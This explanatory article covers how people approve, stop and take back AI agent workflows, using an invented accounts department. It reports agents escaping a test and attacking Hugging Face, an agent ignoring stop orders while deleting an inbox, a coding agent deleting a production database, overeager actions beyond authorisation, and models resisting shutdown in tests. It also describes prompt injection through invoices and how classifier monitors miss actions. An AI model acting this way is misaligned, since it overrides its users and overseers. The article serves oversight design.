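# Human override of AI agent workflows, and staff as passive observers in machine-led organisations

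## What an agent workflow is and what it means to override one

Human override of AI agents is people's power to change the course of work that software plans and carries out on its own. An agent is an AI model, usually a large language model like those behind chatbots, with access to tools that let it update a record, send an email or make a payment as well as write text. An agent workflow is a business process whose steps one or more agents plan and carry out in a repeating loop. Agents have no agreed definition, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for companies from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), but most plan and act with some independence over several steps towards a goal that a user has set. Companies already use agents to write code, answer customers and run office processes.

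An organisation is machine-led when agents start, order and carry out most of the work while people mainly watch. A passive observer is a person who is formally in charge of a process but in practice neither checks it nor changes its course. Such a person may hold every power of override on paper, and much of the difficulty with agent workflows comes from the gap between those formal powers and what the person could actually do in day-to-day work.

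### An invented invoice workflow

A hypothetical company runs 50 agents in its accounts department. They open invoices, match them against orders, query discrepancies with suppliers, update records and make payments. Each agent takes 20 actions an hour, so the department takes 1,000. Most are small, such as reading a file, looking up an order or drafting a query. But 100 are payments or changes to a supplier's bank details, where a mistake costs money. A criminal who gets a false account number into the supplier file will receive the next genuine payment to that supplier, and probably the one after it.

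### The agent loop

An invoice might arrive with an unfamiliar account number at the bottom. Agent products would handle it through much the same cycle, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The cycle involves two pieces of software, the model and the harness. The model reads and writes text. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, holds the accounts and passwords and carries out the actions the model requests. The steps for the invoice are as follows.

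1. The harness assembles a prompt, which is everything the model will read: its instructions, a list of the available tools, the history of the job and the new invoice.
2. The model reads the prompt and writes a response. The response is either a final message or a request to use a tool, in this case to look up the supplier's record.
3. The harness looks up the record.
4. The harness adds the result to the prompt, so that the next reading includes the account number on file.
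5. The model reads again and makes its next request, perhaps to change the bank details. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final message with no request in it.

The person who set the task regains control only at that final message, and according to Bolin, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before sending it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a small programming example in *How the agent loop works*. Someone asks the agent to fix a file's failing tests. In the first round, the harness runs the tests and returns three failures. In the second, it opens two files. In the third, it edits one and runs the tests again, which now pass, and the model reports success. A limit of two rounds would have ended the job before the edit. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes caps on steps, cost and running time as normal practice in production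 systems. That may well be true, but Anthropic's software kit has no limit on rounds by default, so the operator has to remember to set one.

The division of labour between model and harness matters because a request has no effect by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model sends a few lines of structured text that name a tool and the values to use with it. If the request is to change a supplier's bank details, the supplier file stays unchanged until the harness executes the request, and a person can intervene before that happens. The operator can also let a tool run without approval, block it, or require approval for every use, and these settings apply whatever the model requests. IMDA therefore advises companies, especially for higher-risk actions, to block a tool in the surrounding system rather than instruct the agent not to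 use it.

However, a company may run only part of the harness itself. Anthropic runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the customer usually sees the operation only after it is complete. Similarly, Codex's sandbox, a closed-off area that limits what commands can touch, covers the built-in command tool, but Bolin notes that tools from other sources must enforce their own protections.

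Another, simpler problem is that a harness executes whatever its rules permit, including requests whose consequences nobody foresaw. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that in July 2026 some 1,200 OpenAI agents under test found a way to communicate with one another and reached the open internet. Seven hundred of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

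### Four kinds of override

A person can refuse an action, stop the workflow, take it over, or reverse what it has done.

Refusing means turning down a requested action before the harness carries it out. It is the easiest override because nothing has happened yet that needs repair. But a refusal blocks only one action and leaves the loop running. The model receives a rejection message instead of a result and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. A clerk who refuses the change of bank details may get a request a few seconds later to pay the new account number directly. For complex cases, IMDA suggests that the reviewer edit the agent's plan before approving it, which steers the later steps as well as the first.

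Stopping a workflow means halting the loop itself. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* and pointed out that the effect of a stop control depends on how the system treats actions already under way. The system might abort at once or finish the current step, which could determine whether a payment in progress goes through. The aim is a safe state, in which the stopped workflow does no further harm and people can inspect it.

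A workflow is harder to override when it has fifty agents. IMDA describes arrangements in which one supervising agent calls on specialist agents, and others, known as swarms, in which agents work at the same time and hand tasks to each other. Halting one agent in a swarm may achieve very little if other agents already have its work. Perez makes the general point that stopping an activity in one place may leave it running elsewhere.

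Refusing or stopping leaves an invoice unpaid. To get it paid, someone has to take over, which means assuming control of the workflow and continuing the work. In some of the products that Feng and colleagues examined, the user takes control of the environment where the agent was working; in others, the user takes on particular steps of the agent's plan. Taking over is harder than the other overrides because the clerk needs to know where the agent had got to, what it had already promised to which supplier, and how to do the job by hand.

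Reversing means undoing what the agents have already done, which is often impossible. IMDA lists payments, sent communications and permanent deletions as examples of irreversible actions. A change of bank details can be fully reversed only until the next payment goes out. Before then, anyone with access can restore the old account number in a minute. Afterwards, the company has to ask a bank for its money back.

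### In the loop and on the loop

A person in the loop approves actions before they happen, while a person on the loop watches a running process and steps in when needed. The terms are older than today's agents. Human Rights Watch, writing about autonomous weapons in 2012, used "human-on-the-loop" for robots that select targets and deliver force under the oversight of an operator who can override them. The European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI include both arrangements as ways to secure human oversight.

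In practice, the difference is whether the work continues when the person does nothing. Payments wait if a clerk in the loop goes to lunch, but they still go out if the clerk is on the loop. The clerk on the loop also cannot refuse an action, because the harness has already carried it out by the time it appears on the screen. Stopping, taking over and reversing are still possible for as long as the particular action allows.

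Between approving everything and merely watching there is a good deal of room, and IMDA marks out four levels of human involvement:

- the person reviews and approves every action;
- the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as any payment, and the person can pause it or take over at any time;
- the agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount;
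- the agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

Zhou and colleagues treat the choice as a setting in the harness that an organisation can adjust for each task and tool. They also describe escalation, in which the agent runs freely until a sign of risk, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence, brings in a person. The invoice company would most naturally put staff in the loop for the 100 payments and bank changes and on the loop for the other 900 actions. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale, so some such division is hard to avoid.

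A human on the loop can provide very little oversight. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was so limited that the human was effectively out of the loop. Feng and colleagues have the same worry about agents that require their user to watch during sensitive work, since the user may still be complacent or distracted.

### What an override needs

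Each kind of override needs a technical means, the authority to use it, and a person who can judge when to do so. Suppose a clerk notices that a supplier in Leeds has apparently asked to be paid into a new account abroad. The means is a working control that freezes the payment. The authority is an override right, which is a recognised power to override that belongs to a named person or role. Others must respect its use and may not punish it, even if the alarm proves false and the supplier is paid late. The judgement rests on the clerk's knowledge that this supplier has never banked abroad.

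Perez divides the subject slightly differently, asking what can technically be interrupted, who may interrupt it, what evidence justifies doing so and whose knowledge counts. He argues that stopping a machine is an institutional practice, of which the red button is only a part. The questions about evidence and knowledge are separate for a legislator, but for a clerk with one suspicious invoice both largely amount to whether somebody present can tell that something is wrong. IMDA gives the example of people who use agents to write software without the engineering expertise to review how robust it is. These people can still approve or reject the agent's work.

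Even with a very simple machine, some of the requirements can be met without the others. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of a station escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened round his throat. Anyone was free to press the marked stop button beside the escalator. Perez recounts that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and two pulled at him briefly, but none of them pressed the button. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. The riders had the means and the authority to stop the machine, and they needed no expertise to recognise the danger. In the invoice workflow the danger is harder to see, because one fraudulent change of bank details looks, on the screen, much like the 99 genuine actions that arrive in the same hour.

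Perez gives a rough count of what was missing when AI incidents were not stopped. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded some 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported harms, under a protocol he had fixed in advance. No stop occurred in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he retained. Where a stop was possible but did not occur, the gap for informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal or institutional, meaning that someone had a practical way to intervene but nobody had clear authority to use it. The gap for physical harms and for agentic systems was mostly technical.

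On that evidence, the weak point of an agent workflow would be the means of overriding it, but the evidence is thin. Language models did the coding, and the comparison is only between authority and technical capacity, so it does little to explain the clerk who had both and did not intervene in time.

If the invoice company later doubles its agents and halves its accounts staff, which of the three requirements for an override would fail first: the technical means, the authority to use it, or a person able to judge when to use it?

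## Approval gates: actions that wait for a person

A clerk can refuse an action only if they see it before it happens. An approval gate makes this possible by holding the action until somebody decides whether the harness may carry it out. Gates are already common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 let users approve individual actions while the agent worked. Gates are fairly easy to build, but it is much harder to keep the people who review the actions attentive.

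### One change of bank details, from request to record

Suppose the invoice from the supplier in Leeds arrives with its new overseas account number, and an agent asks to change the supplier file. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) sets out a general design for this kind of checkpoint, which would work roughly as follows in the accounts department.

1. **Classification.** The harness compares the request with a list of rules, one of which requires a person's approval for any change of bank details.
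2. **Hold.** The harness leaves the supplier file alone and saves the state of the job, so that work can resume later from the same point.
3. **Presentation.** The request appears on a clerk's screen with the material needed to judge it, such as the old and new account numbers and the invoice itself.
4. **Decision.** The clerk approves, refuses or corrects the request. The harness then either makes the change or sends the model a rejection.
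5. **Record.** The harness logs the request, the agent that made it, the rule that applied, the decision and the time it took.

After classifying a request, the software in Luo and Leon-Garcia's design may pass it to a human or handle it without one. It can allow the request, block it, or "sanitize" it by altering it before letting it through. For example, it might remove another customer's details from an email to a supplier.

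The approval must apply only to the exact action the clerk saw. If the agent can still edit the account number after the clerk clicks, it could submit one the clerk never approved. Reusing approvals carries a similar risk. A harness may save clicks by checking whether an earlier approval covers a new request, but a clerk's approval of one new account for a supplier on Monday does not cover a different account on Wednesday.

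Luo and Leon-Garcia know of no commonly adopted protocol for pausing an agent's work, showing the request to a person and returning the answer, although early proposals exist. Each product therefore handles these steps in its own way. A company that buys agents from three vendors may end up with three different approval screens, and its clerks may have to learn all of them.

### Why an instruction to ask first is not a hard gate

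The simplest gate is an instruction in the agent's prompt to ask a member of staff before changing any bank details. A model will usually comply, but it reads the instruction alongside the invoice and the history of the job, and has to judge for itself whether the instruction applies. It might not count a new account number as a change if the invoice presents it as the correction of a typing error. A criminal could also put text in the invoice for the model to read, an attack known as prompt injection. Wang and colleagues describe relying on a written rule as "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave", because such an attack may have compromised the model that interprets the rule.

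With a hard gate, something outside the model enforces the wait, and the action cannot happen without the person's approval. The simplest version is the harness setting that requires approval for every use of a tool. A firmer version withholds the credentials. The agent's account can add a proposed change to a holding list, but only a clerk's own login can alter the supplier file. For payments, the agents can prepare each one and the company's bank can send the money only after a member of staff signs in and approves it. Neither an error in the harness's rules nor repeated requests from the model would then move any money.

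Luo and Leon-Garcia demonstrated the principle with a small prototype. In 75 runs, they exposed every tool to every agent without changing any agent's permissions. The agents requested 187 actions outside those permissions, and the software carried out none of them. Luo and Leon-Garcia present these counts as a description of the prototype, not as a security evaluation. A script that approved everything stood in for the human reviewers, so the runs are evidence that software can hold an action, but not that a person would have refused it.

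A hard gate protects only the routes that pass through it. If an agent has no permission to edit the supplier file but can run commands on the server that stores it, the gate offers little protection. Wang and colleagues cite a July 2025 incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a production database, the live one a business depends on. They attribute it to a configuration that gave the agent write access to production systems during a development task. Withholding that access would have protected the database whatever the agent's instructions were.

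### Deny, allow or ask

If a person had to approve all 1,000 actions that a company's agents take each hour, its accounts department would soon be unable to function. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) describe the usual way to decide which actions need approval. The harness first blocks any request that matches a deny rule, even if another rule permits it. It then carries out any remaining request that matches an allow rule and sends the rest to a person.

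The sorting depends on whether the company can undo the action and how much harm the action would do if it were wrong. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. A company without Anthropic's data can reasonably leave likelihood out of its sorting rule, because the finance director can work out what a misdirected payment would cost but could only guess how often an agent will make one.

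For the invoice workflow, the result might look like this.

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Harm if it is wrong | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice or look up an order | Nothing to undo | Very small | Always allow |
| Correct an order number in a record | Yes | Small | Always allow |
| Send a supplier a routine query | No | Usually small | Always allow |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Only until the next payment | Large | Ask a person |
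| Make a payment | Often not | Up to the full amount | Ask a person |
| Delete payment history or alter the gate's own rules | Perhaps not | Very large | Always deny |

Neither test is enough on its own. Nobody can unsend a query, but a mistaken one wastes only two minutes of a supplier's time. A change of bank details is easy to reverse at first, but it is among the most dangerous actions in the table.

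Some actions are better denied outright than sent to a person for approval. No one in accounts has a good reason to let an agent delete the payment history, and a clerk who is asked often enough may one day click yes. Anthropic takes this approach with its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes "hard denies", which are actions the product's automated check is designed never to approve, such as sending a company's code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

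Because allow rules take effect before a request reaches a person, a rule that is slightly too broad can remove the clerk from a decision without anyone intending it. For example, "Allow updates to supplier records" also allows changes to the supplier's bank account, which is part of the record. The company would do better to give bank details a separate tool with its own rule.

Sorting actions one at a time can also miss harm that comes from a sequence. Luo and Leon-Garcia give the example of an agent that reads a database and then sends a message outside the organisation. Each action may be acceptable alone, but together they may leak confidential data. To catch this, the harness needs to factor in the agent's earlier actions.

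People agree only moderately on which actions are risky. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports an agreement score of 0.52 among reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Payments are probably easier to agree on, because money gives everyone a common measure. But two sensible clerks could easily disagree about the risk of an email that discloses why a payment is late. The company needs to settle such cases in its rules, or the answer will depend on who reviews the action.

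### Who may change the rules

How well an approval gate works depends on its settings. Claude Code lets users write rules that allow commands to run without a prompt, and the person who writes such a rule is usually the one the prompts annoy. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer, and that many of these rules were broad enough to permit practically any command.

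Wang and colleagues observe that every click on "always allow" widens an agent's permissions, and that the products have no principled way to narrow them again. An expiry date on each exception would help. A clerk tired of approving a trustworthy supplier's invoices could exempt that supplier for a month, after which the invoices would need approval again unless somebody renewed the exemption.

The people and agents whose actions a gate controls should not have permission to loosen it. Luo and Leon-Garcia apply this to the software that coordinates the agents. The software may propose changes to the workflow, but a separate, fixed-rule check compares each proposal with the approved specification, and changing the specification needs independent authorisation. Zhou and colleagues describe a similar layered arrangement, in which each project has its own settings but these cannot override the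 organisation's limits. In the invoice company, the finance director might set the rule on bank details, and clerks could make it stricter for a supplier they distrusted but could not relax it. Many accounts departments already prevent the person who enters a payment from also approving it.

### When nobody answers

If an agent requests a payment of £18,000 at twenty past five on a Friday, after the clerk who approves payments has gone home, the harness needs a rule for what happens next.

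If the gate refuses by default, an unanswered request lapses after a set time and the payment isn't made. The supplier may be paid late, and the company could lose a discount or a supplier if this happens often enough. If the gate proceeds by default, the payment goes out unless someone objects before the deadline. This removes the delay, but it moves the clerk from "in the loop", where payments need their approval, to "on the loop", where they can only step in to stop them. A criminal could then get a false invoice paid by sending it just before a bank holiday, when nobody is at work to object.

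When nobody answers a request involving payments or bank details, refusing is clearly the better default. A late payment is embarrassing, but the company can fix it on Monday, whereas it may not be able to recover a misdirected one. Proceeding makes sense when waiting is more dangerous and the action is easy to undo. For example, if an agent asks to suspend payments to a supplier whose account looks compromised, the harness should suspend them even if nobody answers. The clerk can lift the suspension later.

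Wang and colleagues find the same dilemma in how products set an agent's boundaries before work begins. Open defaults cause little friction but more incidents, while closed defaults are safe but get in the way. They found no product with a principled middle course. For timeouts, at least, there are some practical compromises. The request can pass to a second named person before it lapses, and the agents can work on other invoices while they wait. The model should be told that nobody was available, because it may respond to an ordinary refusal by trying another route to the same payment. The log should also record the timeout separately from a refusal, so that it doesn't show a clerk refusing a request that nobody read.

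### Approval fatigue

Approval gates fail mainly because, after enough requests, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, a problem called approval fatigue. Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. In March 2026, Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93% of these prompts. In August, it gave the figure as 97%.

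An acceptance rate is weak evidence of fatigue, since most requests are harmless and should be approved. A controlled study that Anthropic published in August provides stronger evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task in a test environment. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

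Fatigue is a plausible reason for the fall from 17% to 5%, but it does not explain why about five in six testers approved the dangerous command while they were still fresh. Part of the reason may be that the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose. They also knew they were in a study, though not what it measured. An accounts clerk who would have to explain a missing £18,000 would presumably look harder, at least before tiring. But if one clerk handled all 100 gated requests in an hour, they would reach the fiftieth after about thirty minutes.

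Wang and colleagues write that a single coding task, such as reorganising the part of a program that handles logins, can produce dozens of approval prompts, each of which interrupts the developer. They compare these prompts to browser security warnings, which they say users clicked through more than 90% of the time without reading.

Some people respond to the interruptions by removing the gate. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks turned off. A company that adds gates after every incident may therefore end up with less protection than before. Its policy will still describe a person approving each action, but *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) notes that once approvals become a formality, an agent has more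 autonomy in practice than the policy states.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* treats human attention as a limited resource that the company has to allocate. It compares a gate that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. The second gate may catch more risky actions in theory, but each additional request makes the reviewer more likely to approve the next one unread. On this view, adding a low-risk action to the approval queue weakens the protection against high-risk ones.

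### What the clerk sees, and how much at once

A clerk who sees only "update supplier 4471, field 12" is likely to approve the request without thinking. The clerk needs to see that the supplier in Leeds has used the same British bank for years, that the new account is abroad, that the only evidence for the change is the invoice itself, and that a payment of £18,000 is due on Thursday. With those facts side by side, it is fairly obvious that the clerk should telephone the supplier on the number already on file.

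The facts shown to the clerk should come from the company's own records. If the agent writes the summary, an invoice that has misled the agent will also shape what the clerk reads. Anthropic addressed a related problem in its machine reviewer for Claude Code by removing the agent's own explanations from the reviewing model's input, so that they cannot lead it to a bad decision. A human reviewer may want the explanation, but it would be sensible to put it below the evidence and label it as the agent's account.

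The other choice is whether the harness sends each request as it arrives or collects, say, forty and presents them together at three o'clock. A batch interrupts the clerk less and allows comparison, so a payment ten times the size of the rest stands out. But an "approve all" button turns forty decisions into one. Batches suit routine payments to established accounts reasonably well if the clerk can remove individual lines. The harness should send changes of bank details one at a time.

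Some evidence suggests that people think harder about larger units of work. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans, against 3% of individual permission requests. The two rates are not fully comparable, because a user may reject a plan simply to get a neater approach, not because it is dangerous. Still, users of the same product object far more often when they are shown something they can understand and have an opinion about. In the invoice workflow, a clerk might approve the morning's proposed payment run as a whole and then see only the requests that depart from it.

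### Machine approvers

If people approve 97% of requests, a company may reasonably consider having software approve them instead. Claude Code's auto mode does this with a classifier, a model that allows or blocks requests. Routine actions such as reading files skip the classifier. For the rest, a quick check flags doubtful actions and a slower check reconsiders them. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and an instruction to find a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision returns to a person. If the agent is running with nobody to ask, the harness ends the run.

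OpenAI has a similar system for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that replaces the user in reviewing Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox. OpenAI's documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", meaning that the working agent gains no new access.

In March, Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own employees' use of Claude Code, and the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of them, or about 40. It also missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had tried something dangerous beyond what the user had authorised. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because it consists of actions that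 an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards.

The quick check alone missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, fewer than the full system, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. If accounts work resembled coding, the quick check would wrongly block 85 of the invoice company's 1,000 actions an hour, and the full system would wrongly block four. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for fewer interruptions. A company makes much the same tradeoff when it decides how many requests to send to a clerk.

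In the August study, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers saw, while the testers themselves blocked 13.6%. The classifier blocked a command that the tester had approved in 800 cases, and the tester refused a command that the classifier allowed in only six. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, a model graded the sessions, and the two groups of users may have been doing different work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer without interruption. Even so, the gap in the controlled study is too large to dismiss, and the classifier is very probably a safer reviewer than a developer who clicks through every prompt.

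Wang and colleagues argue that people remain indispensable because a model that reviews another model may be open to the same manipulation, and because some decisions depend on facts that only the user knows. They also cited industry practice, since none of the 21 products they examined relied on a language model alone to decide whether an action was safe. That evidence quickly became outdated. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The point about missing facts still holds, because a classifier has only the information the harness supplies, whereas a clerk can remember a conversation with the supplier or call to check.

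In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode, which relies on its classifier, "is not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Yet in one study, people caught fewer than one dangerous command in seven. The advice is consistent with that result if a careful reviewer with a few important requests performs much better than a tester with a long stream of minor ones. That seems likely, but Anthropic reports no measurement of such a reviewer in either post.

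The invoice company could therefore use a classifier for the 900 minor actions, where a miss does little harm, and keep a hard gate with a clerk for the 100 payments and bank changes. The classifier could also check those 100 requests before they reach the clerk, and refuse them but not approve them. Some genuine payments would then be held for a second look.

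## Stopping a running workflow and taking the work back

Approval gates don't catch every problem, and most actions at the invoice company never go through one. When something goes wrong, staff have to stop work that is already under way, find out what the agents have done, and often finish the job themselves. Stopping the agents does not undo their earlier actions, which may include emailing suppliers, scheduling jobs for Monday and sending money to the wrong account.

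### Three ways to stop a machine

Factories had to settle what "stop" means long before offices had agents. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. Schneider Electric, in *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?*, describes them by what happens to the power supply of the actuators, the parts that make a machine move:

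- a category 0 stop cuts the power immediately;
- a category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled halt, then cuts it;
- a category 2 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

Cutting the power at once can make a robot arm less predictable. In a category 0 stop, each joint brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave its programmed path, according to the *Glossaries* of one robot manual. In a category 1 stop, the arm keeps to the path. ABB's IRC5 robot controller uses category 1 by default for its automatic stop. The motors brake the arm, and the power goes off after about a second, according to *Protective stop and emergency stop*. Category 2 is unsuitable for emergencies and is only for changing a machine's operating mode, according to wenglor's *Stop Category*.

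An agent workflow has no motors, but its access to the model and to the company's accounts plays much the same part as power.

| Category | Equivalent in an agent workflow | When the invoice company might use it |
|---|---|---|
| 0: cut off at once | The harness abandons the current step and the agents lose all access | An agent is sending the customer list to a stranger |
| 1: finish, then cut off | The harness completes the current step, accepts no more, and the agents then lose access | Agents have been relying on false account numbers |
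| 2: pause, ready to continue | The harness halts after the current step and the agents keep their access | A clerk wants to look at one odd invoice |

Unlike a machine, which may need power to hold a heavy load in place, a harness can save the state of a job and still revoke the agents' credentials. This gives the company the main benefit of a pause, that work can resume where it stopped, without leaving fifty agents able to make payments.

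### When an abrupt halt does damage

Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of a machine's working area while it coasts to rest after a stop. Perez gives more serious examples. A sudden stop can injure people on an escalator. In a process plant, it can cause the release operators wanted to prevent, so they have to shut the plant down in a set order. On a railway, halting one train affects others across the network.

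In accounts work, the danger is that a stop leaves a job half-finished. To pay an invoice, the harness must at least send the payment to the bank and then mark the invoice as paid. If a category 0 stop falls between these steps, the money has gone but the invoice is still on the unpaid list, and a clerk who takes over may well pay it again. If the harness does the steps in the opposite order, a stop between them could leave the company's records showing a payment that the supplier never received.

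A database can guarantee that two changes are made together or not at all. That guarantee doesn't extend to the bank, which keeps its own records. The harness can at least log each payment with a unique reference before sending it. After an abrupt halt, a clerk can look for that reference in the bank's records and see whether the money left.

An immediate cut-off is still right when the next few seconds could do more harm than a few muddled records. For most errors, letting the current step finish has almost no downside, but the choice is harder when that step may itself be the harmful one. According to Schneider Electric, machine builders choose stop categories through a risk assessment, and a company running agents could do the same for each tool they use. The harness could, for example, finish reading a file but abandon any payment it has not yet sent.

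### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI safety and alignment, was using OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers, to sort her email. She had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox. She could not stop it from her phone. *AI doesn't think like a human* quotes her as saying, "I had to run to my Mac mini like I was defusing a bomb."

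*AI × CYBER* reproduces part of the message log. Yue told the agent to stop and do nothing. The agent then looked for all the remaining old email, with a note to keep looping until it had cleared everything. She typed a second instruction in capitals, and the agent carried on across her accounts.

Yue's request for confirmation and her orders to stop had the same weakness, because both were text for a model to read. The request may have disappeared altogether, since the harness condenses a job's history when it grows too long for the model to read at once, and an early instruction can drop out. Some harnesses halt the loop themselves when they receive certain stop messages. Others only add the message to the model's prompt, which doesn't stop a command that is already running. OpenClaw appears to have only added Yue's messages to the prompt.

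Some models have also resisted being stopped in tests, so a stop must not depend on the model's cooperation.

Yue had to reach the Mac mini because the agent was running there, but the emails were in online accounts. Someone who can sign in to such an account from a phone can usually withdraw an app's access to it, which would have stopped the agent from deleting more emails. This is hard to think of while an inbox is being deleted, so it is worth writing down beforehand. An accounts department needs a similar control that the clerk can use from anywhere without going through the agent's chat window.

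One person's account of one incident can't show how often agents ignore an order to stop. But Yue works on AI safety and was watching when the deletions happened. A clerk with less technical knowledge who discovered the problem an hour later would presumably do worse.

### The UK's advice on emergency shutdown

In response to several incidents, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published interim advice on 20 August 2026 for organisations that build or run agents. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* cites a government-backed assessment in July, in which researchers found 19 instances of agents taking autonomous actions that involved real people or organisations. In the most serious, an agent tried to tamper with an open-source software project. The attempt failed, and the researchers found no evidence of real-world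 harm.

The NCSC's central point about emergencies is that "you should always be able to 'pull the plug'" and halt agents immediately. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that organisations may need to cut the agents' network access and their connection to the model, as well as stop the AI process itself.

The agent loop explains why cutting one connection or shutting down one computer may not stop an agent. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) says "There's no single plug to pull." If the harness loses its connection to the model, it receives no new requests, but it may still carry out the last one. If it loses network access, it can't reach the bank, but it may still be able to alter files on the same machine. An agent that runs on several computers will keep running if one is shut down.

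Much of the advice concerns preparation, and several of the measures Turner describes make it easier to stop a workflow later. The NCSC wants each agent to have its own identity, separate from those of staff and other systems. If all fifty agents share one login, the company can't halt one that misbehaves without halting the other forty-nine. Anthropic had a similar problem on a much larger scale in June 2026, when, Perez recounts, the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. It had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

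The NCSC also recommends credentials with the shortest practical lifetime. If an agent's access to the supplier file expires every fifteen minutes, a login that staff overlook in an emergency will soon stop working. Another option is a proxy, software between the agent and the outside service that adds the credentials to each request so that the agent never holds them. Staff can then withdraw access in one place.

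People outside an organisation sometimes notice a problem with its agents first. According to Perez, Hugging Face stopped the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. The NCSC therefore encourages organisations to make their agents' activity easy for third parties to identify, for example by adding identifying information to outgoing messages. A supplier that receives 300 strange queries overnight should be able to find out whose agents sent them and whom to call.

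Staff may be too slow to stop a workflow in some incidents. Axios reports that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set itself the goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". An automatic stop would be useful in an accounts department at three in the morning, but a false alarm could leave genuine invoices unpaid until staff arrived. The NCSC suggests starting with experiments in office hours and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

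Formal guidance will replace this advice. In October 2026, the government was still working with the NCSC and the AI Security Institute on how organisations should respond to incidents involving agents, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026).

### Stopping the invoice workflow in mid-run

At 10:40 on a Friday, a supplier in Leeds calls to ask where its £18,000 is. A clerk finds an overseas account number in the supplier's record and a payment to that account the day before. A broad allow rule for "updates to supplier records" had let an agent change the number without approval. The clerk who approved the payment saw that the account number matched the one on file. Since Monday, agents have also changed the bank details of three other suppliers in response to similar invoices.

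A sensible order for the next hour would be as follows.

1. Block new actions. The clerk, who has the right to order this stop, uses a control in the harness that refuses every new request from the workflow. Harmless steps already under way can finish. Speed matters here, because at 1,000 actions an hour, five minutes spent looking for an administrator would allow about 83 more actions, eight of them payments or bank changes.

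2. Revoke the agents' credentials. The block covers only requests that pass through the harness, so administrators also withdraw access at the supplier file, the email system and the bank. Acora's *Is your business prepared to shut down an AI agent* lists credentials, the connections that programs use to reach one another, and the account that hosts the agent. Changing a password may leave an existing session logged in, so the administrators need to end those sessions too.

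3. Reach sub-agents and scheduled jobs. An agent may have started other agents, and any of them may have scheduled work for later. A job to chase an order at 6 a.m. on Monday will run even if the agent that created it has stopped. The administrators therefore need a list of everything that runs on the workflow's behalf. If nobody kept one, they should leave network access closed until they have made it.

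4. Find the instructions already sent. Staff search the logs, the outgoing email and the bank's records for everything the agents have sent since Monday. They mark each item as waiting, carried out or unknown. In this case they find the £18,000 payment, a second payment of £7,000 that the bank will send to a haulier in Hull on Monday, and four emails confirming the new account numbers.

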